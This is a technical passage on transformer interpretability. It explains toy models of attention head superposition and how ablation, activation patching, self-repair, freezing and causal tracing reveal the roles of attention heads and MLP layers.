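Two months later, Anthropic published a correction. The researchers had studied a simpler model and found that two heads are enough for a large number of OV-incoherent skip-trigrams, with no errors.

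In their algorithm, outlined in the first section, one head looks up the completion for the current token and the other cancels the lookup if [0] is absent. If [0] is present, the cancelling head attends to it and writes nothing. Otherwise, it attends to the current token and writes the exact opposite of the lookup.

| Text so far | Lookup head | Cancelling head | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0] … [1] | raises [4] | attends to [0], writes nothing | [4] |
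| [0] … [2] | raises [5] | attends to [0], writes nothing | [5] |
| [1], without [0] | raises [4] | attends to [1], lowers [4] equally | all tokens equally likely |
| [2], without [0] | raises [5] | attends to [2], lowers [5] equally | all tokens equally likely |

Adding another skip-trigram that starts with [0] takes one more entry in each head's OV table and no more heads. The width of the heads eventually limits the number of such skip-trigrams, because a narrow OV circuit can keep only a limited number of entries distinct. The same algorithm would handle the three *keep* phrases in the first section without any interference. The hand-made table there shows that two heads can share three phrases by superposition, but it doesn't show that superposition is necessary. *Summing Up the Facts* also gives a theoretical example with three tasks in two heads.

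A neuron could store the lookup head's associations, [1] → [4] and [2] → [5], just as well, and so could the direct path if the embeddings were trainable. In either case the model would need only the cancelling head, so the number of heads a set of patterns requires depends on what the rest of the model can store.

Ablation would give a misleading picture of this small model if every test prompt contained [0]. Removing the cancelling head would then change nothing, and the lookup head would appear to do the whole task alone. On prompts without [0], however, removing the cancelling head makes the model predict [4] after every [1]. Only these prompts show that the cancelling head makes the prediction depend on [0].

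Anthropic found that trained models are less tidy than the table, with the two heads dividing the skip-trigrams between them. For example, head A might do the lookup for [1] and the cancelling for [2], while head B does the reverse. Head A would then raise [4] in some contexts and lower [5] in others, so it would look polysemantic when examined alone, even though the two heads together implement a simple rule.

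After working this out, the researchers were no longer sure that "attention head superposition" was the best name for their example, at least in the strict sense where features are directions in activation space.

### Two heads with reversed preferences

In *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, Greenspan and Wynroe (2023) later proposed a different reason for heads to share work. They kept the current token fixed and made the right answer depend on a combination of two earlier tokens. The information a head should copy from one of those tokens then depends on the other, which the head may not be attending to. They call such tasks OV-coherent.

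The inputs are sequences of integers from 0 to 11. The numbers 1 to 4 are signals, 5 to 11 are noise, and the model makes its prediction at a final 0. Each sequence contains two signals, possibly the same one twice, and each of the ten unordered pairs has its own answer token. The model has one attention layer with two heads of width 5, no MLP and no layer normalisation, and it solves the task perfectly.

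Each head learned a strict ranking of the signals and attended almost entirely to the highest-ranked one present. The two rankings were the reverse of each other, which guarantees that the heads together attend to both signals. In the example Greenspan and Wynroe describe, the two rankings, from highest to lowest, are 2, 3, 4, 1 and 1, 4, 3, 2.

The order also carries information about signals that are absent. If the first head attends to 3, the sequence cannot contain a 2, because the head would have attended to that instead. It can therefore leave out the answer for the pair 2 and 3. In idealised form, the heads raise these answers:

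| Signal attended to | Answers raised by the head that prefers 2 | Answers raised by the head that prefers 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1+1 | 1+1, 1+2, 1+3, 1+4 |
| 2 | 1+2, 2+2, 2+3, 2+4 | 2+2 |
| 3 | 1+3, 3+3, 3+4 | 2+3, 3+3 |
| 4 | 1+4, 4+4 | 2+4, 3+4, 4+4 |

For a sequence with a 3 and a 4, the head that prefers 2 attends to 3 and raises three answers. The head that prefers 1 attends to 4 and also raises three answers. The only answer both heads raise is 3+4. The same holds for all ten pairs: both heads raise the correct answer, and at most one raises any given wrong answer. As with the four strings in the previous section, this works because tokens compete for attention.

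Greenspan and Wynroe presented the model as an example of heads computing in superposition. They also noticed that one head of width 4 or more can solve the whole task, as can two heads of width 1. Models with heads narrower than 3 sometimes split their attention between signals in ways that were much harder to follow.

### Ten patterns, four features

The one-head solution suggests that the task is simpler than it seems. Lawrence Chan, an interpretability researcher, described how it works in a comment on the post. The head attends equally to both signals. For each signal, it gives 3 points to the answer for that signal twice and 2 points to every other answer that contains the signal. A sequence with a 3 and a 4 gives 4 points to the answer 3+4, 3 points each to 3+3 and 4+4, and at most 2 to anything else. A sequence with two 3s gives 6 points to 3+3 and 4 to every other answer that contains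 a 3.

This is essentially the voting scheme that Nichani and colleagues used for facts. Counting combinations of inputs and answers gives ten patterns, but the head only has to represent which of four features are present, and a width of 4 is enough to distinguish them. Each head in the main model had a width of 5, so either head alone was wide enough for all four features.

A model can therefore have more patterns than heads without superposition. Skip-trigrams are one way to list what a model does, and a short rule may produce a long list, as it does here and in Anthropic's two-head model. To show superposition, a researcher has to identify the features and show that the model represents more of them than it has room for.

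Chan set out the distinction more fully in *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* (2024). The superposition explanation of polysemanticity is that features correspond, at least approximately, to directions and that there are more features than dimensions. Neurons can still be polysemantic if either claim is false.

One of Chan's examples is a network with four neurons that multiplies two numbers, $x$ and $y$. A good way to do this with ReLU neurons is to approximate two squares and subtract them:

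$$xy = \tfrac14 (x+y)^2 - \tfrac14 (x-y)^2$$

The network has four neurons for a problem with only two dimensions, and the neurons work with $x+y$ and $x-y$. A researcher who varies $x$ and $y$ one at a time will find neurons that respond to both, and may wrongly conclude that they are polysemantic. Chan also points out that a network could in theory memorise data in something like a hash table, with no meaningful features, although the known constructions probably require weights too extreme for ordinary training to find.

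Chan objects that a strange-looking division of labour between attention heads is weak evidence about superposition: "You might just not understand the algorithm the model is implementing!" In Chan's view, Anthropic's first model split the task in a natural way that the researchers had not thought of, partly because they expected a one-layer model to be a collection of skip-trigrams.

One of the two creators of the reversed-preference model largely agreed, but defended the version with two heads of width 1. In that version, the heads' combined output lies in a plane, so the model has to distinguish ten answers using two numbers, and four signals share two dimensions. This is a better example of superposition than the version with wider heads, which the creators had analysed in detail because its plots were easier to read.

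Chan thinks superposition probably explains a substantial part of the polysemanticity in real models, and he has no clear example of a real model where something else does.

A later toy model leaves the same ambiguity. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) studies a small transformer that learns to use examples given in its input. Attention from its second-layer heads to the correct token levelled off at about 80%. The researchers suggest that these heads act in superposition, based mainly on how the heads interact, and call the evidence preliminary. Heads that correct one another would also be consistent with an exact algorithm like the lookup and cancellation.

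### Five known features in two heads

In January 2024, Anthropic researchers avoided the problem of counting attentional features by defining the features in advance. They created five "true" features, each with its own attention pattern and OV circuit, and asked whether a model could fit them into two heads.

The five OV circuits were random and stayed fixed. For each training example, the researchers filled a residual stream over several tokens with random numbers and generated a random attention pattern for each feature. Both the patterns and the OV circuits were sparse, with most entries zero. The target was the ReLU of the sum of the five features' outputs.

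The model received the five attention patterns and learned only a mixing matrix, a table with two rows and five columns. It used this table to blend the five patterns into two, and then used it again to blend the five OV circuits into two. Let $m_f$ be the column for feature $f$, a pair of numbers that gives the feature's share in each head. Multiplying out the two blended heads shows what they write at position $i$, before the ReLU:

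$$\sum_f \sum_g (m_f \cdot m_g) \sum_j A^f_{ij}\, W^g_{OV}\, x_j$$

The terms with $f = g$ are the target, if each column has length 1. The other terms are interference, in which information follows one feature's attention pattern but passes through another's OV circuit. They would vanish if all five columns were perpendicular, but a plane has room for only two perpendicular directions. If the columns were spaced evenly around a circle, for example, each feature would overlap with its two neighbours by 0.31 and with the other two by −0.81.

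The researchers plotted the five columns of the trained model as points in a plane. The arrangement strongly resembled the regular shapes in *Toy Models of Superposition*, such as the triangle in the first section.

The sparsity of the OV circuits mattered, because the researchers mostly saw no signs of superposition when they made the circuits dense. The formula suggests why. Whenever one feature attends to a token, the other four OV circuits also act on that token and cause interference. Dense circuits spread this interference across the whole output. With sparse circuits, most of it lands where the correct output is zero, and the ReLU removes the negative part.

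This model has a stronger claim to superposition than its predecessors because it is known to have five features and only two heads. He et al. count it as a direct demonstration. It shows that training will pack attentional features into too few heads when the features are sparse and nothing else is available, but not that language models contain such features, because the researchers supplied them. They also supplied the attention patterns, so the model didn't have to produce them with a QK circuit and a softmax, and the blended patterns could even be negative. Jermyn and colleagues later mixed patterns in the same way in an 18-layer language model, where the features have to be inferred.

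Crowding can also occur inside a single head. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) includes a preliminary experiment in which heads of width 5 and 10 had to match pairs of features, with as many as twice the number of pairs as the head's width. The singular vectors of a head are the perpendicular directions into which its weights decompose, ranked by strength. When the head had room for all the pairs, each got its own direction. When there were too many, most of the surplus pairs shared the weakest direction, where the head could no longer tell them apart and sometimes matched a feature from one pair with a feature from another. The features with the greatest effect on attention kept their own directions. The strongest features in such a head are therefore easy to read and the rest are unreliable, whereas in the blended heads the interference affects every feature.

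### Addition with 32 narrow heads

At a hackathon in 2023, Thaman and colleagues tried to force a transformer to combine heads on a less artificial task, adding two six-digit numbers. The model had one attention layer, no MLP, and 32 heads. Each head was only 2 dimensions wide, so that any interesting behaviour would have to come from several heads together.

They wrote the numbers with the last digit first, so the model would read the digits in the order people add them. To predict the third digit of the sum, the model has to read the third digits of both numbers. It also has to read the second digits of both numbers and of the sum to determine whether to carry a 1. After training on 25,000 sums, the model reached about 98% accuracy on new ones.

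Thaman and colleagues then switched off all heads but one and recorded the score of the correct first digit of the answer. They did this for each of the 100 possible pairs of digits that determine that first digit, and repeated the test with other heads. For any pair, some heads raised the correct digit's score and others lowered it, and the heads that raised it differed from pair to pair. The researchers concluded that the model stores its circuits across several heads.

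Single-head tests are more trustworthy here than in deeper models. With one layer and no MLP, no head takes another head's output as input, so switching off the others does not change what the remaining head computes. Apart from normalisation, each test shows what that head adds to the scores. The tests are therefore good evidence that the work is distributed across heads.

The digit-pair circuits are weaker evidence of superposition. Thaman and colleagues treated each pair of digits as a separate attentional circuit, which gives 100 circuits for 32 heads. But we could also describe the input to this step with 20 features, one for each of the ten possible digits in each of two places, and 20 is fewer than the heads' combined 64 dimensions. One head arranged the ten digits roughly in a circle, which hints at a more compact code than a list of pairs. The researchers left working out that code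 for later.

Heads that only add up fixed votes from each digit cannot get the last digit right for all four of the sums 1 + 1, 6 + 6, 1 + 6 and 6 + 1. The first two end in 2 and the last two end in 7, which is the same structure as the four strings ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. Unless normalisation compensates, some heads' attention must therefore depend on the digits, which means that two digits together can have an effect that neither has alone.

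Thaman and colleagues also wanted to look for attention superposition in a one-layer TinyStories model with 21 million parameters and 16 heads, but could not find a way to do so during the hackathon. Their plan required a fixed task in which the heads had to distinguish at least 17 possible next tokens. They also needed to separate attentional features from information memorised in the MLP neurons, a distinction they thought would be hard to define and might depend on the task. The two-head lookup shows that the first condition is too weak, because two heads can be enough to distinguish 17 next tokens. It also illustrates why the separation is difficult, since the lookup could be in a head or a neuron without changing the model's predictions.

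### Giving each pattern its own head

If attention heads share patterns, one remedy is to train a replacement layer whose heads do not. Researchers have tried this on OV-incoherent skip-trigrams with a gated attention block, which has twice as many heads as the original attention layer and learns to reproduce that layer's output from the same input.

Each head in the block has an extra gate between its QK and OV circuits. For each pair of positions, the gate multiplies the attention weight by a value from 0 to 1. A penalty discourages several heads from opening their gates for the same pair. It raises each gate's value to the power 0.6 before adding them up, so one gate at 1 gives a penalty of 1, while two gates at ½ give about 1.32. The penalty is therefore lower when a pattern is concentrated in one head than when it is split across several. The size of the value and output weights is also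 fixed, because otherwise training could shrink the gates to reduce the penalty and enlarge those weights to compensate.

In the main experiment, the original model had four heads and had learned five skip-trigrams, from [0] … [1] → [6] to [0] … [5] → [10]. Four of them each depended on a single head, while [0] … [4] → [9] needed all four heads. In the gated block with eight heads, each skip-trigram had its own head, and the block still predicted it correctly when the researchers removed any or all of the other heads. The method also worked on two other trained models.

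The designers acknowledge that they knew the skip-trigrams in advance and used them to choose the number of heads and check the result. They also report that the block learned nothing when the penalty was too strong and kept the sharing when it was too weak. They did not thoroughly compare the block with an ordinary attention layer of eight heads, so some of the improvement may come from the additional heads alone.

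The penalty also applies only when heads in one layer connect the same two positions. It would not separate the heads in the reversed-preference model, which usually attend to different signals, or heads that share a pattern across layers. It would also have difficulty with three heads that work in pairs, A with B on one job, B with C on another and C with A on a third. Six heads could do these jobs in three separate pairs, but every job would still use two heads, so the penalty would not favour that arrangement.

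Even when the method succeeds, the block reproduces the original layer's output but may compute it differently. The researchers did not work out how the original model handled its five skip-trigrams, though they noticed that its heads did not always attend fully to [0]. If the model used a lookup and a cancellation, a block with one head per skip-trigram would describe the same behaviour more simply but misrepresent the mechanism.

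### Independent computations in shared heads

The most recent toy models come from a different tradition, in which researchers specify the process that generates the data and derive what an ideal predictor must compute. In these models, heads can share a computation even when the model has capacity to spare.

The toy models build on a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. At each step it moves to each of the other two states with probability $x$ and otherwise stays where it is, and each state is more likely to emit one particular token. To predict the next token, a model has to estimate the current hidden state from the tokens so far. A token becomes less informative about the current state as it ages, and its influence shrinks by a factor of $\zeta = 1 - 3x$ with every step.

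In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) trained one-layer transformers on Mess3. With $x = 0.15$, which makes $\zeta = 0.55$, a head's attention decayed by a factor of 0.55 per token of distance, as theory predicts. Its OV circuit mapped each earlier token to a shift towards one of the three states. These models did have an MLP, and its role was fairly distinct from that of attention. Attention added up a separate correction for each token, and the MLP reshaped the total at each position into the correct estimate.

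When $x$ is greater than ⅓, $\zeta$ is negative, so a token's influence changes sign with each step back. With $\zeta = -0.4$, the weights for tokens one, two and three steps back are −0.4, 0.16 and −0.064. Attention weights cannot be negative, and Piotrowski and colleagues found that a one-head model learned an incomplete solution and predicted worse. A two-head model learned the full pattern. One head supplied the positive part and the other the negative part, and their OV outputs pointed in opposite directions. The two heads shared a single computation because it needed negative weights, not because the model had too few heads.

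*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) runs five such processes, or factors, in parallel and combines them into one stream. Each factor emits a hidden sub-token. The model receives only a single number, out of 432 possible ones, that stands for the combination of sub-tokens, and nothing in the data marks the five parts.

Tracking five factors separately takes 10 dimensions, 2 for each factor, while tracking every combination of their hidden states would take 242. In a four-layer transformer, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the 120-dimensional residual stream, and the factors occupied nearly perpendicular subspaces. The separation began in the token embeddings, before any attention. This is close to the opposite of superposition, since the model had far more dimensions than it needed and kept the factors apart.

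The heads need not keep the factors apart. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (ICML 2026) studied transformers trained on factored processes and found that a head may specialise in one factor, combine with other heads to handle one factor, or contribute to several. Which of these happens depends on the factors' decay rates, the number of heads and the course of training.

This is because each factor's update constrains only the total that the heads write into its subspace. For example, two heads can update two factors with decay rates of 0.4 and −0.4 if head A attends to tokens at even distances and head B to tokens at odd distances. Head A writes both updates with a positive sign, and head B reverses the sign for the factor with the negative rate.

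| Tokens back | Head A's attention | Head B's attention | Total for the first factor (A + B) | Total for the second factor (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.064 | 0.064 | −0.064 |

Each head puts the rest of its attention on the current token, where the embedding can compensate for it. Neither head corresponds to a single factor, and removing head B would damage both factors. Neither attention pattern shows the steady decay that the data require, but the totals in the last two columns are still exactly right.

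Simplex, Shai and Riechers's research group, has published predictions about such cases for two Mess3 processes. If both have a rate of 0.7, they should share one head, because they need the same attention pattern. Rates of 0.7 and 0.3 should take two heads, and 0.7 and −0.3 should take three, since the negative rate needs two of its own. Rates of 0.7 and −0.7 should take only two, because they can share heads in the way the table shows. Mess3 cannot have a rate below −0.5, so testing this last case would require rates closer to zero, such as 0.4 and −0.4. If the predictions are right, the number of heads a model needs depends on how many distinct attention patterns its computations need, rather than on how many computations there are.

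*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* introduces a measure called effective subspace attention to recover the separate computations. It combines the heads' attention patterns with what their OV circuits write into a given subspace, showing how much an earlier position contributes to one factor through all the heads together. In the example above, the simplest version of this measure is the signed sum in each of the last two columns. The study found that the measure can follow the predicted pattern precisely even where the individual attention maps are unreadable. Using it requires knowing which subspace belongs to which computation. In these toy models, this is known from the generating process, but in a language model researchers have to find the subspaces first.

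## Removing, freezing and tracing components

Researchers designed the data for the toy models, so they could work out what a good predictor has to compute. No one can do this for ordinary language, so researchers change a component of the language model and see how its predictions change. They can remove the component's output, freeze its weights during training, or copy its output from one run into another. The result depends on what replaces the component and which other components are still working.

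### What takes the place of a removed component

Every attention head and MLP neuron adds a vector to the residual stream, so an experimenter who removes one has to decide what to add instead. Zero ablation adds nothing. Mean ablation adds the component's average output over a large sample of text, which keeps the constant part of the output and removes only the part that varies. Resample ablation adds the component's output on some other text.

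Zero, mean and resample ablation can have different effects. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 after a true statement and 1 after a false one, and later layers use the difference to tell the two apart. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0. Mean ablation sets it to 2 if true and false statements are equally common. Resample ablation sets it to 3 or 1, depending on which text the experimenter draws.

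Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three on one scale. Let $a$ be the neuron's normal activation on a statement, and let $m$ be the midpoint between $a$ and its activation on a matching statement of the opposite kind. Setting the activation to $v$ then delivers a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{v - m}{a - m}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the signal as it was, 0 removes it, and −1 replaces it with the signal for the opposite kind of statement. In the example, mean ablation delivers a dose of 0. Zero ablation delivers −2 on a true statement and 2 on a false one, so it doubles the signal on both and also reverses it on the true one. Ahmad and colleagues calculated these doses for four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. With both zero and mean ablation, the dose varied from one pair of statements to the next.

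In activation patching, the experimenter replaces an activation with one chosen to test a specific question. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates the procedure with two landmarks. The experimenter runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it continues with *Paris*, and saves its activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", which it continues with *Rome*, and repeat this second run with one activation replaced by its saved counterpart. If the prediction shifts towards *Paris*, the saved activation carried information about which landmark the text mentions.

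A patch can only reveal components that respond differently to the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a patch from "Il Colosseo è dentro" to its English equivalent would locate where the model represents the language of the text. It could miss the lookup of the landmark, which is the same in both prompts.

The direction of the patch matters too. Noising copies an activation from a corrupted prompt into a normal run to test whether the original activation was necessary. Denoising copies a normal activation into a corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient to restore the prediction. Heimersheim and Nanda show the difference with an invented circuit that completes *Nobel Peace* with *Prize*. One head copies *Nobel* to the position of *Peace*, where an MLP neuron detects the two words together and raises the score of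 *Prize*. The corrupted prompt consists of random words.

| Patched activation | Noising: effect on a normal run | Denoising: effect on a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the copying head | *Prize* disappears | none |
| Embedding of *Peace* | *Prize* disappears | none |
| Output of the neuron | *Prize* disappears | *Prize* returns |

Someone who used only denoising would attribute the prediction entirely to the MLP neuron. Restoring the head's output alone has no effect, because the neuron also needs the embedding of *Peace*. Restoring the neuron's output works because it comes from a run in which the neuron had already received the head's output. Redundant components cause the opposite problem. If either of two heads is enough for a prediction, noising one changes nothing, while denoising either one restores the prediction.

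### Dividing the cost of removal

Suppose that we remove all the attention heads from a small model, then all the MLP neurons, then both, and measure the loss each time. The loss is lower when predictions are better. These numbers are invented:

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Intact | 2.0 |
| Without attention | 3.5 |
| Without the MLP | 2.8 |
| Without both | 3.9 |

Removing attention from the intact model costs 1.5, but removing it from a model that already lacks the MLP costs only 1.1. The MLP is likewise worth 0.8 or 0.4, depending on the order. The two costs measured from the intact model add up to 2.3, although removing both parts costs just 1.9. The discrepancy is the interaction between them:

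$$3.9 - 3.5 - 2.8 + 2.0 = -0.4$$

The interaction is negative because some of the model's performance needs both parts, so the loss from each ablation includes all of that performance. If the two parts were backups for each other, the interaction would be positive, since removing either one alone would do little harm.

In a one-layer model, the MLP has access only to the current token once the attention heads are removed. The 0.4 it still contributes must come from better predictions based on that token, and the other 0.4 of its 0.8 depends on information that the heads moved. This assumes that the MLP works normally on the unfamiliar input it receives without the heads.

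Averaging over the two orders gives attention 1.3 and the MLP 0.6, which do add up to 1.9. This average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain. It splits the shared 0.4 equally by convention, and no experiment has shown that each part contributed half of it.

Interactions between heads can change during training. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examined two third-layer heads that help Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters, interpret ambiguous words. Early in training, removing both heads damaged that layer's representations much more than removing either one. By the end, removing one of them did nearly as much damage as removing both.

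*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that larger models lost between 3.6% and 63.7% of the benefit they normally get from seeing a block of random tokens a second time when the five heads with the strongest induction behaviour were removed. The smallest loss was in GPT-2 large, which has about 774 million parameters. In the four models where removing the five heads alone mattered, the effect of removing them plus the effect of removing the other heads in a connected group was well over the effect of removing the whole group.

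Patching one component at a time does not measure the interaction between components. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) measured a version of this interaction for pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million parameters. They used prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". In the circuit that completes these prompts, "name mover" heads copy *Mary* to the output, and earlier heads stop them from attending to *John*. The interaction was typically 2.6% of a name mover's own effect, but its largest value within a typical run was 17%.

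The researchers held the name mover's output fixed, so the result shows that the two heads' outputs combine almost additively in the final scores. It does not measure the earlier heads' main effect, which is to change the name mover's output.

The neuron that detects *Keep* … *in* shows how much this can leave out. If we remove the head but hold the neuron's output at its normal value, the score of *mind* stays the same. Removing the neuron lowers the score by 2 points, with or without the head. The interaction measured this way is therefore zero, even though the neuron could never activate without the head.

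### Compensation by later components

Removing a component may do little harm because later components make up for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this in a 7-billion-parameter model, where removing one attention layer caused another to increase its effect. This makes it unclear whether to credit a prediction to the layer that normally makes it or to the components that take over.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured such compensation on ordinary text in models including Pythia-160M. They calculated each head's direct effect, the amount its output adds to the score of the correct next token without passing through other components. They then replaced the head's output with one from unrelated text. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and replacing its output lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated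 for 0.3.

Part of this compensation comes from layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream according to its length. A head's output often points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the stream, and the normalisation then scales up what is left. Suppose the head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's score of 10, and removing it increases the scaling factor by 2%. The new score is $9.5 \times 1.02 = 9.69$, a loss of 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no later head or neuron has responded to the removal. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, and they treat this figure as rough.

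The choice of ablation also affects the rescaling. In the last layer of Pythia-160M, where no later component could respond, zero-ablating one head sometimes raised the correct token's score even though the head itself had been raising that score.

MLP neurons also compensate when a head is removed, which matters more for separating the head's contribution from the MLP's. Suppose that a head adds 1 point to a score and a later neuron, responding to the head's output, subtracts 0.7. Without the head, the neuron no longer subtracts anything, so the score falls by only 0.3. When Rushing and Nanda ablated a head just before the final MLP layer of Pythia-160M, the neurons that compensated most had usually lowered the correct token's score before the ablation and lowered it less afterwards. Different neurons did this for different texts, and none was among the ten most important on more than 16%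 of the tokens examined. The measured effect of removing a head therefore includes a change in the MLP's output.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that such opposition explains self-repair in general. On their account, later components already oppose the head or neuron in the intact model, and ablation lifts that opposition rather than triggering a reaction to the damage. If so, the response should change in proportion to the signal's strength, rather than switch on when the signal is lost. Of 81 neurons and other weight directions that could respond, 68 had linear effects, and 52 of those opposed the signal. But the main evidence comes from a single task, judging statements true or false, and from directions chosen because they affect words about truth.

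Results from Pythia-410M fit this account only in part. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports an experiment that removed ten retrieval heads one by one. Some later heads normally suppress tokens that the model is already predicting, and this suppression almost disappeared, as the account predicts. Other heads acted as backups and contributed more. Cutting only the direct input from the retrieval heads to the backup heads did not have the same effect, so the backups must respond to more than the loss of that input.

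### Models trained with frozen parts

Ablation tests components that were trained together. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) instead froze some components at their random starting values and trained the rest.

One study compared a standard transformer with three variants: one with frozen MLP weights, one with frozen query and key weights, and one, called MixiT, with random attention patterns that were the same for every text. MixiT's heads still mixed information from different positions, but they could not adjust their attention to the text.

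In the retrieval task, the model received up to 30 pairs of tokens, followed by the first token of one pair, and had to output the second. In the memorisation task, it had to store in its weights 262,144 arbitrary pairings of a key with one of 512 values. The models in the memorisation comparison had two layers and fewer than a million trainable parameters. The researchers also trained larger versions on Wikipedia text, but not of the model with a frozen MLP.

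| | Standard | Frozen MLP | Frozen query and key weights | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval accuracy | 100% | 100% | 97% | 11% |
| Memorisation accuracy | 100% | 19% | 69% | 67% |
| Bits stored per trainable parameter | 2.98 | 1.13 | 2.25 | 2.18 |
| Loss on Wikipedia text | 2.78 | not given | 3.07 | 3.73 |

MixiT memorised well but could barely retrieve, while the model with a frozen MLP retrieved perfectly but memorised badly. This is good evidence for the shorthand that heads route information and neurons store it, at least as a description of what each part learns most easily.

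Freezing the query and key (QK) weights does much less harm than fixing the attention patterns. The attention scores also depend on the residual stream, so the model can learn embeddings and value weights that make a random QK circuit useful. In one model with frozen QK weights, a first-layer head attended to the previous token and a second-layer head used the result to find the answer, which is the usual induction mechanism. Retrieval therefore needs attention that depends on the text, but it doesn't need trained QK weights.

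The model with a frozen MLP had half as many trainable parameters as the standard one, which explains part of its low memorisation accuracy. It also stored less per parameter. Even so, it memorised 19% of the pairings, about 50,000, with no trained MLP weights to store them in.

Attention also contributed more to memorisation than expected from its size. Training the query and key weights added about 66,000 trainable parameters and raised accuracy from 69% to 100%. The extra pairings memorised amount to about 730,000 bits, or 11 bits for each added parameter. Since the whole standard model stored only about 3 bits per parameter, the trained attention weights probably helped the other weights to store more. Dong and colleagues likewise conclude that attention and MLPs work together in memorisation.

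### Which part learns an association first

When attention heads and MLPs can both learn an association, training may still favour one of them. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, studied this with a two-layer transformer and a task that mixes a fixed association with one that changes from sequence to sequence. Each sequence contains several copies of a trigger token, followed half the time by an answer chosen afresh for that sequence and otherwise by a "noise" token that is the same in every sequence. The model has to find the answer in the context and also learn that the noise token often follows the trigger.

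The trained model correctly gave the noise token a probability of about one half. Removing the second-layer MLP raised the probability of the answer to about 0.98. The second-layer attention had learned to attend to places where the answer followed the trigger and to ignore places where the noise token followed it. In this model, removing the MLP almost perfectly separates what the attention computes from what the MLP memorised.

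This happens because attention is uniform at the start of training, so a head outputs an average over the whole context, in which the trigger has little weight, while the MLP reads the trigger directly. Chen and colleagues proved a version of this for a one-layer model with a linear feed-forward layer in place of the MLP. Let $\alpha$ be the probability of the noise token and $N$ the number of other tokens. With equal learning rates, the first training step raises the noise token's lead by an amount proportional to $\alpha$ through the feed-forward layer and to $\alpha/N$ through attention. For $\alpha = 0.5$ and $N = 65$, these factors are 0.5 and about 0.008. Once the feed-forward layer predicts the noise token, further training pushes attention towards the answer.

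In a model with no MLPs, attention learned both associations. Its value matrix stored the link from trigger to noise token in directions with small singular values, separate from the directions used for the answer. So although attention can store this link, the MLP stores it in the full model because the MLP learns it faster.

The researchers looked for the same division in Pythia-1B by truncating its MLP weights. This method, which Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps only the strongest singular directions of a weight matrix. After "Madrid is located in", truncation lowered the probability of *the* from 0.50 to 0.03 and raised that of *Spain* from 0.08 to 0.30. On 100 sentences like the one about Mary and John, at one stage of training, truncation made the correct name 12.3 times as likely as *the*, up from 2.3 times.

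These results do not separate memory from computation, because of how Chen and colleagues define their terms. They call a prediction a distributional association if it depends only on the last token, and in-context reasoning if it combines several tokens. Predicting *Spain* from *Madrid* … *in* therefore counts as reasoning, although the model must have learned in training that Madrid is in Spain. The directions left in the truncated MLPs may still store that fact. The experiment shows that the weaker directions favour generic continuations such as *the*. In this example *the* was not a mistake, since the full model went on to write "the north of Spain".

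Truncation also removes something useful. On a benchmark of school mathematics problems, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 44.7% to 46.1% with one worked example in the prompt, but lowered it from 56.0% to 53.8% with eight.

### Tracing a recalled fact

Earlier work on where models store facts patched models with a billion parameters or more. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a form of denoising. They ran the model on a factual prompt and saved its activations. Then they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, such as *the Colosseum*, so that the model no longer predicted the answer. Finally, they restored one saved activation at a time and measured how much of the answer's probability returned. Restoring the activations of MLP layers at the subject's last token had a large effect, and the researchers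 concluded that these layers store facts.

Geva and colleagues (2023) attributed a larger role to heads because they found that some OV circuits could themselves recall an attribute, such as a country's capital. The two findings are compatible, since an MLP layer can add information about a subject to the residual stream, and a later head can extract the attribute the question asks for or supply it from its own weights.

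*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) challenged the use of tracing by showing that its results did not predict which layer was best to edit. If tracing finds the layer that stores a fact, changing that layer's weights should be the best way to change the fact. One likely reason for the mismatch is that all layers add to the same residual stream, so an edit to another layer can write a new answer strongly enough to outweigh the old one, even if that layer never stored the fact. A successful edit therefore does not show where the original fact was stored, either.

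The added noise is another weakness. Heimersheim and Nanda note that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, a model can give the right answer even when no activations are restored. They recommend replacing the subject with a different one instead of adding noise.

Later work found that the result also depends on the model. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the tracing on 17 models, with 100 facts that the model had answered correctly. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, restoring early MLP layers recovered the answer best, as in the original study. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, restoring early attention layers had the larger effect. A DeepSeek model showed the same pattern as Qwen, but it adds little independent evidence because it is a retrained Qwen model. All four models have between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters.

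A second test gave a different result for Qwen. Choe and colleagues restored the subject's information but kept one type of component in its corrupted state. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA, keeping the early MLP layers corrupted greatly reduced the recovery. In Qwen, keeping the early attention layers corrupted made little difference. They concluded that this test had failed to suppress attention properly. They then set the updates from five consecutive layers to zero, which again suggested a larger role for attention in Qwen.

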